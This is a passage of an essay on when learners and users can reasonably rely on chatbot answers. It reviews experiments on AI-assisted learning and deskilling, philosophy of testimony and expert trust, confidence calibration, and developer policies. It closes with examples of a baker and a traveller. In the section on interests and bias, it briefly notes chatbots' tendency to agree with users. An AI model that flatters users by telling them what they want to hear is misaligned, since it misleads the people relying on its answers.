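*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which prior knowledge did not predict which students gained most from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to study language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better on the final exam. Grades did not predict who gained most either, but skill at prompting a chatbot and at filtering and verifying its output did.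 Some students with little of this skill did no better with ChatGPT, or did worse. The students rated their own skill, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence.

These results may differ because the students had different tasks. Anand and Idan's students had three days to learn and no assignment that ChatGPT could do for them. When there is an assignment, a beginner has more reason to let the chatbot do it. If that is right, beginners lose the most opportunities by following the strategy, but many would need help using a chatbot effectively to gain much from dropping it. Anand and Idan gave some novices a list of the essential topics in a recommended order, and those novices' results varied less.

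### Whether familiar ground protects learning

A defender of the strategy could argue that losing these opportunities is good for learners. A student who can't ask a chatbot about new material has to struggle with it, and people learn by struggling. Two well-known experiments seem to support this.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students had only their books and notes, some also had a plain version of GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' guidance and avoided giving away the solution. Compared with students who had no AI, practice scores were 48% higher with the plain version and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those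 who had never had it. The tutoring version did little or no harm.

These students were practising what they were learning in class. Many could reasonably have felt that they knew something about it, so the Greek students' rule might well have allowed them to use the chatbot. The plain and tutoring versions covered the same subject but gave different kinds of help, so the comparison is weak support for a rule about subjects.

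In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

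The gap was widest on debugging, the skill of finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them to debug. Programmers need the same skill to check code written by AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
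|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Let the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
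| Repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the last row tried to verify their work by asking the chatbot, and they learned the least. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that one approach causes more learning than another. Stronger programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts.

Larger studies had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in total, in which AI help improved immediate results but made people do worse afterwards without it. The harm was mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who had used AI mainly to explain things kept most of their advantage on the test a week later. Those who had used it to draft their essays wrote better ones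 on the day but lost that advantage when they wrote without it.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed this research in November 2026. They collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than students who use it to produce work, and that neither use helps consistently. Most of the studies took place in universities, and none shows whether gains last longer than a few weeks.

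Students rarely admit to copying answers, so one of the reviewed papers looks for indirect evidence. After ChatGPT came out, students on an American maths platform spent less time on practice problems written as text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which aren't. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems.

The review also casts doubt on some popular advice. One of two experiments comparing kinds of help for university students found no significant benefit from making them attempt a task before they could use AI. In another experiment, 199 American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that started with encouragement and hints. That is hard to reconcile with the Turkish result, unless the teachers' guidance made the hints in the Turkish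 study useful.

Most of these experiments don't separate the harm of wrong answers from the harm of not doing the work, and only wrong answers are a reason for epistemic safeguarding. Both may have played a part in one experiment Sivenas cites, in which 153 Taiwanese high-school students took a six-week programming course. Those who used ChatGPT for the last three weeks achieved less than the others, and the researchers blamed unclear explanations and errors as well as overreliance.

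Safeguarding may protect beginners who would otherwise let a chatbot do their work. But it also keeps students who would have asked a chatbot for an explanation from doing so, and it lets experienced students have the chatbot do their work in subjects they know. The evidence better supports a rule that students ask for explanations and do the exercises themselves.

### How the checkable area can shrink

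A safeguarder uses a chatbot most on the subjects they know best, and relies on that knowledge to catch its errors. If using the chatbot weakens that knowledge, they will be able to check fewer subjects.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants. Engineers automate as much of a plant as they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operators whatever is too hard to automate. The operators then mainly watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, because something unusual has gone wrong, but the operators no longer get the routine practice that would keep them skilled. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it.

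Bainbridge pointed out that the first generation of supervisors can draw on skills they learned running the plant by hand, but their successors never had that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

A historian who has a chatbot write every summary of a period is in the position of Bainbridge's first generation of operators. They can check the summaries because they once read the sources, but a student who has always used summaries has no such reading to check them against. Still, the historian gets some practice if they compare each summary with what they remember, while an operator watching a dial may have nothing to do for hours.

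Direct evidence that AI weakens people's ability to check is limited. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested 67 people three times over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new headlines unaided. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week one, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

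MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a fall compared with before the study started, but both scores come from tests that people took just after using the chatbot. Accuracy on the tests they took before using it, which better measure what they could do alone, fell by 6.8 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired, or briefly dependent on the chatbot, and had partly recovered by the next session. No group judged the news for a month without AI, so nobody knows whether people would have got worse anyway.

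An earlier short-term experiment by the same group, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), tested 80 people. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot's help and returned to 60% on new items without it, so they had neither learned to detect fakes nor lost any ability.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists during their normal work at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without it. The comparison covers 1,443 patients.

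A six-point drop matters because a missed adenoma may grow. But the researchers compared two periods and had no control group of clinics without AI. If the patients in the second period were healthier, or the doctors more rushed, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have been paying less attention because they were used to a machine pointing things out, and that lapse would be easier to reverse than lost skill. Contractor and Reyes cautiously call the pattern "consistent with deskilling", whereas MIT News writes that doctors who used AI got worse at detecting cancer, which the study didn't measure.

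These results and the debugging scores are reason enough to keep practising, even though they don't show how fast the skill of checking fades. The historian could write one summary in five without help and compare it with the chatbot's. This would keep their knowledge in use and show them how many of the chatbot's errors they still catch.

### One learner and a loaf of bread

Someone who remembers no chemistry can still learn from a chatbot why bread rises without taking its word for it. Suppose she bakes every week, so she knows that dough rises with yeast and stays flat without it, that it rises faster in a warm kitchen, and that a good loaf is full of bubbles. Before she asks the chatbot, she writes down her guess that yeast makes some kind of gas.

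The learner first asks what a cold kitchen does to dough, a question she can answer herself, and the chatbot correctly says that it slows the rise. Then she asks something slightly beyond what she knows, which is where the gas in the dough comes from. The chatbot replies that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps.

To check this, she stirs yeast and sugar into a bottle of warm water and yeast alone into another, then stretches a balloon over the neck of each. An hour later, only the balloon on the bottle with sugar has swollen much. This is good evidence that yeast makes gas from sugar, but the balloon would look the same whatever the gas was. So she looks in a school chemistry book, where she confirms that the gas is carbon dioxide and finds that the process is called fermentation. She writes both claims in a notebook, along with how she checked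 each.

Next she asks what salt does. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says that it feeds the yeast. A week earlier she would have had no reason to doubt this, but now she knows that yeast feeds on sugar. She makes two small pieces of dough, one with salt and one without, and the unsalted one rises faster. A baking book confirms that salt slows yeast down, and she adds that to the notebook instead.

A few days later, she explains the whole process to a friend without the chatbot or her notes. She gets stuck on how the dough holds the gas, which she had read about but never checked, so she asks about that next.

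## When it is reasonable to trust an answer one cannot check

The baker read in a school chemistry book that the gas in her dough was carbon dioxide. She couldn't tell carbon dioxide from any other gas, so she trusted the book. Most people would call that sensible. A strict safeguarder wouldn't accept the same sentence from a chatbot, so something about chatbots would have to justify treating them differently from the book.

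### Nobody can check most of what they know

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

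Hardwig argues that people can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. A patient may not understand why a cardiologist reads a heart trace a certain way, and may lack the talent ever to understand it, but is still justified in believing the diagnosis. It would be less rational for the patient to read up a little and diagnose themselves, because they would be replacing a better inquiry with a cruder one.

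Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent a further 60. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that we must say either that people can know things without having the evidence themselves or that only the group knows them.

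This refutes the view that people should believe only what they can check. Epistemic safeguarding doesn't depend on that view, because someone who won't ask a chatbot about their heart can still ask a cardiologist. But the rule needs a justification beyond the user's inability to check.

Hardwig also requires that a chain of people relying on each other end with someone who has the evidence, a condition chatbots don't always meet. If a chatbot explains correctly why bread rises, the chain runs back through its training text to chemists who did the experiments. The 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper had no such source. A user can't see this difference by reading the two answers.

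### Whether a listener needs reasons to believe a speaker

Philosophers disagree about how much a listener needs to know about a speaker before believing them. In the eighteenth century, Hume held that people trust testimony only because they have observed that it usually matches the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought nature, or God, had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. On Reid's view, a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt.

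The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the modern versions of both positions. C. A. J. Coady, who sides with Reid, objects that nobody could meet Hume's demand. To find out whether Alice is reliable, one might ask Bill, but then one has to find out whether Bill is reliable. No one has time to confirm enough reports about history, medicine and biology to know that such reports are generally true. Under Hume's demand, small children would also have no right to believe their parents, since they haven't lived long enough to test them.

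Elizabeth Fricker, who sides with Hume, thinks the listener needs a reason to trust this speaker on this occasion. She doesn't think the listener has to show that testimony in general is reliable. Testimony is too varied for that, since the same friends may be very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics. Critics reply that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel has hardly any reason to trust that particular stranger, and yet seems entitled to believe the answer.

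Reid's side has trouble ruling out gullibility. Suppose some aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and it says that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Someone who finds it has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be odd to believe it.

A chatbot is a bit like the notebook, because Reid based his presumption on human nature, which a program doesn't share. Unlike the notebook, though, chatbots have a record that users know something about. It includes many right answers and some confident wrong ones, and Reid's followers agree that a known reason for doubt can cancel the presumption. The two sides therefore probably end up close together on chatbots. The user needs some positive reason to think the chatbot is reliable on this kind of question, but doesn't need to be able to check the particular answer.

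### Whether a chatbot is a speaker at all

When a student tells P. D. Magnus that they come from Vermont, he assumes that they know where they come from and are being sincere. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) concludes that this kind of trust makes no sense for a chatbot, which has no beliefs in the usual sense and so can't be sincere or insincere. But he also believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and that trust doesn't depend on sincerity. He asks whether a chatbot's answer deserves even that much trust.

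Magnus considers five ways in which people judge claims they find online. They can ask whether the source has authority, whether it writes like someone who knows the field, whether the claim is plausible, whether the source was right on points the reader already knew, and whether other sources agree. He thinks all five work badly for chatbots. For example, people who write like physicists usually know some physics, because people learn the style and the subject together, but a language model can learn the style separately.

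Plausibility helps to rule out nonsense. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that this is wrong, because two of the names don't match. But Magnus doesn't think plausibility is enough reason to believe an answer, since the chatbot may produce a guess in the same form as an assertion.

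Magnus's argument that a chatbot can't be an authority is less convincing. He says it represents only what people write, with no independent connection to the world. But he trusts the shop's website, which has no concern for the truth either, and Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct whether or not Claude cares about the truth. What matters to a user is how often the answers are right, and on that Magnus argues more convincingly that reliability varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and that companies keep changing their models. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer. He concludes only that people who trust a chatbot should be able to explain why.

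*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives the example of a commuter who crosses a bridge without understanding the calculations behind it, relying on engineers who do. Hila thinks that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, although the models have no access to the justification. On this view, people have a duty to understand the reasons for their beliefs in their own field, and elsewhere to keep evaluating how reliable their sources are. This permits a good deal of reliance on chatbots outside one's own field, which strict safeguarding forbids.

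Hila worries that if chatbots become very reliable, people may stop trying to understand things, which would leave fewer people able to justify anything and less good text for the models to learn from. Hila allows that this could correct itself, because a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people an incentive to produce more. Long computer-checked proofs also fit the theory poorly. Few results are more secure than the Fermat proof, but nobody has followed all 13 million lines of it, so nobody has the kind of understanding that Hila values most.

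Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google reach a similar view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They ask how an AI system would have to behave to deserve trust, setting aside what goes on inside it. It would need proven competence in the relevant field, and it would have to behave honestly and admit the limits of its knowledge. Its claims would also have to be falsifiable, meaning that it lays out its evidence and reasoning so that others can prove it wrong, and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

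Falsifiability could help people who can't check a chatbot's conclusion. Someone who knows nothing about boilers can't tell whether theirs needs a new expansion vessel. But if the chatbot adds that, if this diagnosis is right, the pressure must climb whenever the heating is on, they can look at the gauge. Marchal and colleagues admit that current models' accounts of their reasoning may be plausible without matching how the model reached its answer. They also cite evidence that people sometimes rely on a system too much just because it gives an explanation. The gauge is still a useful check because its reading doesn't depend on whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning.

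### What is left of the evidence people use to judge experts

A juror who hears two experts disagree about a blood sample can't settle the matter from their own knowledge of blood. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how such a novice could still be justified in trusting one expert over the other, and finds five possible kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
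- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including their qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- their past record

Goldman was writing about people, and each kind of evidence changes when the expert is a chatbot.

**Arguments.** Only other experts can assess much of what an expert argues. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and take this as a sign of greater expertise. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, since a lawyer can coach a witness to produce them. This sign is almost worthless with a chatbot, because a chatbot can smoothly answer nearly any objection, even a correct one. Its arguments are more useful when they include a step the novice can test, like the boiler's pressure.

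**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second opinion can be worth nothing at all. Let H be a claim, X the event that one expert believes it and Y the event that a second expert does. Learning that both believe it multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H).

The first fraction is the evidence from the first expert, and the second is what the second expert adds. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Blind followers therefore don't make a guru more credible, even if there are a thousand of them.

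Two chatbots are rarely that similar, but developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose a user has no idea whether an answer is yes or no, and asks a model that is right 90% of the time. A second model is about equally accurate, but it repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes and agrees with 95% of its right answers. When both say yes, the second model's agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, which raises the chance from 90% to about 93%. If their errors were independent, it would rise to about 99%, so a user who assumes independence will put the remaining risk at about 1% when it is closer to 7%.

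David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is easy to apply too widely. If a hospital tests several models and builds its advice line on one of them, the advice line will repeat that model's answers, but the hospital's choice is still some evidence that the model is good. The formula can allow for this, provided the user doesn't assume that every copy is a blind follower.

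Scores on standard tests are the nearest thing a chatbot has to qualifications. A user who relies on them is trusting the testers, and Hardwig would see nothing wrong with that. But a patient can infer more from a medical degree than a user can from a test score, because a doctor who passed the exams will probably also know when a question is out of date or outside their field. Marchal and colleagues point out that most tests of factual accuracy are narrow sets of questions drawn from fixed sources, so they don't measure whether a system keeps up with new information. They add that current models often confuse established fact with inference, opinion and speculation. A general score is also weak evidence of accuracy on a particular subject, such as tenancy law, so a test on questions like the user's own is much more useful, if one exists.

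**Interests and bias.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot is a poor source on whether its developer's subscription is better than a rival's, because the developer has products to sell. Its tendency to agree with the user is also a bias, and an unusual one because its direction varies from user to user.

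Goldman thinks that a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest for a novice to detect, since asking another expert won't reveal it. Chatbots could also share a bias in this way. Marchal and colleagues warn that if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, those systems may all come to favour the same ways of framing a problem and weighing evidence.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can judge it, he argues, because they can later check some statements that they couldn't check when the expert made them. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can see that the car starts after the mechanic's repair. Since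 there were many possible repairs, a run of successes is unlikely to be luck.

Chatbot users can easily collect this evidence by noting how often a suggested printer fix worked, or whether a cake made from a suggested recipe rose. The method fails for answers that never become checkable, such as an interpretation of the causes of the First World War. It also requires the expert to stay much the same. Goldman allows trust to extend from a proven expert to the people that expert has trained, but a company can replace a chatbot overnight with a version that is better at most tasks and worse at the one whose results the user had been recording.

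### How sure the answer sounds

People also judge an expert by how certain the expert sounds. A listener learns something from "I'm fairly sure, but ask a pharmacist" if the speaker says it only when in doubt. According to Magnus, this doesn't work with chatbots, because their confident or timid wording comes from settings unconnected to the claim.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) supports him about chatbots' usual wording but suggests that developers can change it. In an experiment, people read a model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates were mostly too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became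 more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The wording of an answer can therefore be informative, but only if the developer has tied it to the model's confidence scores. Even then, it can't be more informative than those scores, which separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Marchal and colleagues also report that models tend to be overconfident.

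A user can find out whether a chatbot's hedges mean anything by counting how many of its hedged and unhedged answers are wrong on subjects they know. If 15 out of 50 hedged answers are wrong, and only 5 out of 50 unhedged ones, the hedges are worth attention. If the two error rates are about the same, the user should ignore the tone. The result might not apply to other subjects.

### From subjects one knows to subjects one doesn't

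People who use chatbots on familiar subjects will sooner or later be tempted to reason as follows:

1. The chatbot was right where I could tell.
2. This other subject is similar.
3. So the chatbot is probably right here too.

The first step relies on the user's ability to notice errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong and the user catches 40% of errors, which is near the upper end of what people managed in the experiments on doctors and puzzle solvers. The user will notice four errors and conclude that the chatbot is right 96% of the time. Dividing the number of errors noticed by the detection rate gives a better estimate, in this case 4/0.4 = 10 errors.

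A run of answers without visible errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the decision model, with a loss of 50 from a wrong answer, 17 right answers in a row were enough to justify unchecked use, provided the user knew they were right. A user who catches only 40% of errors needs 44 answers with no error noticed.

The second step, inferring that a source that is accurate on topics one can check is also accurate on others, is harder to assess. Magnus points out that it would be a strange coincidence if an ordinary source's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. A historian whose book is accurate on the ten battles I know about is probably accurate on the eleventh. Magnus thinks that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is little evidence of its reliability on the next, and he found that the inference can fail when he asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. The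 thesis appears under that name in only a handful of papers, but it belongs to a much-discussed argument about inductive risk, which concerns how bad it would be for a scientist to accept a false hypothesis. When he asked about the thesis with no introduction, ChatGPT said that it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first, it often answered well, but the good answer made it more likely to give a bad one about the thesis, in several paragraphs that were often terrible.

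Magnus used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current chatbot could search for the papers. A more general reason for caution is that the coincidence may not be strange. An amateur who learned about Napoleon from popular books knows what those books repeat, and a language model has also seen those things most often. Both may become unreliable at about the same point, when the questions turn to minor officers and provincial tax records. If so, the amateur will have tested the chatbot only where it is most reliable.

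How similar two subjects are for a chatbot probably depends on how much people have written about them, how far the writers agree, how recently the facts changed and how many steps of reasoning the answer takes. People tend to group subjects differently. Someone who sees a person solve a hard equation will reasonably expect that person to be able to add up a restaurant bill, and may expect the same of a chatbot.

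For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected nearly 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing the result on another. People generalised predictably, but the models' abilities often followed a different pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would have trusted them with, because their successes had encouraged people to rely on them in the wrong places. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may have fewer surprising gaps, but where gaps remain, a model's successes would still mislead people about what else it can do.

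The novelist Michael Crichton described the opposite error in a 2002 talk. A reader finds that a newspaper article on a subject they know well is full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. They then turn the page and read about foreign affairs as if the rest of the paper were accurate. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it.

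Trusting a newspaper's foreign coverage after finding errors in its science coverage isn't always as foolish as Crichton suggests, because the foreign correspondent may be excellent even if the science reporter is not. A chatbot user has less reason to trust answers on one subject after finding errors on another, since the same model usually writes about both. The Greek students avoided this mistake when they concluded that ChatGPT could be wrong on any subject.

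A chatbot's failures on one subject can justify caution on another, even though its successes don't justify trust there. A wrong date in a biography is weak evidence about how often the chatbot errs on chemistry, but it is strong evidence that a fluent, confident answer can be false, so fluency is no guarantee. The students needed only this to reach their conclusion. To infer from success, a user would have to estimate how often the chatbot is right on a subject where nobody has counted.

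### What the developers say about reliance

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, rejects the strict version of safeguarding. It accepts that people may rely on Claude for things they can't verify, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. It also says Claude should avoid encouraging forms of dependence that users wouldn't endorse if they thought about it.

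OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, addresses the question mainly through how a model expresses doubt. Its 2025 versions rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Someone who can't check would want the same order. On dependence, OpenAI is more concerned with emotional reliance and tells its models to support users' ties to other people.

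Both documents describe the companies' aims. In Goldman's terms, they are the expert's own account of its standards, and the expert has an interest in being trusted. Anthropic's condition that trust respond to reliability is also demanding for ordinary users, who would have to hear that a new version had become worse at Scottish law and then change their habits. Marchal and colleagues propose that developers keep a public log of significant model updates and retract false outputs, which would at least give users information to act on.

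### Three questions from a traveller

Suppose someone who speaks no Hungarian is going to Budapest and asks a chatbot when to use the polite form of "you". She can't check the answer, but she has good reasons to accept it. Language courses have covered the point many times and mostly agree, the chatbot's maker gains nothing from a wrong answer, and a mistake would lead to an awkward moment. With so little at stake, the chatbot doesn't have to be right very often to be worth asking. She will also see how people react within a day or two.

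Next she asks whether she can appeal against a fine from a ticket inspector on the tram. This answer deserves less trust, even though it may sound just as sure. The rules are local and may have changed, fewer people have written about them, and the chatbot's success with Hungarian grammar is almost no evidence that it knows Hungarian transport law. She could trust it to tell her which office to contact, since the wrong office would soon correct her.

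Suppose a forager in Hungary asks a chatbot whether the mushrooms she has picked are safe to eat. If she puts the loss from a wrong answer at 100,000 and the gain from a right one at 10, the chatbot would have to be right more than 9,999 times in 10,000 for her to act on its answer. Showing that it is this reliable with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 correct identifications in a row, and she has no record of any. But many Hungarian markets have trained inspectors who examine foraged mushrooms, and she can reasonably believe one of them even if she can't tell a death cap from a field mushroom herself.
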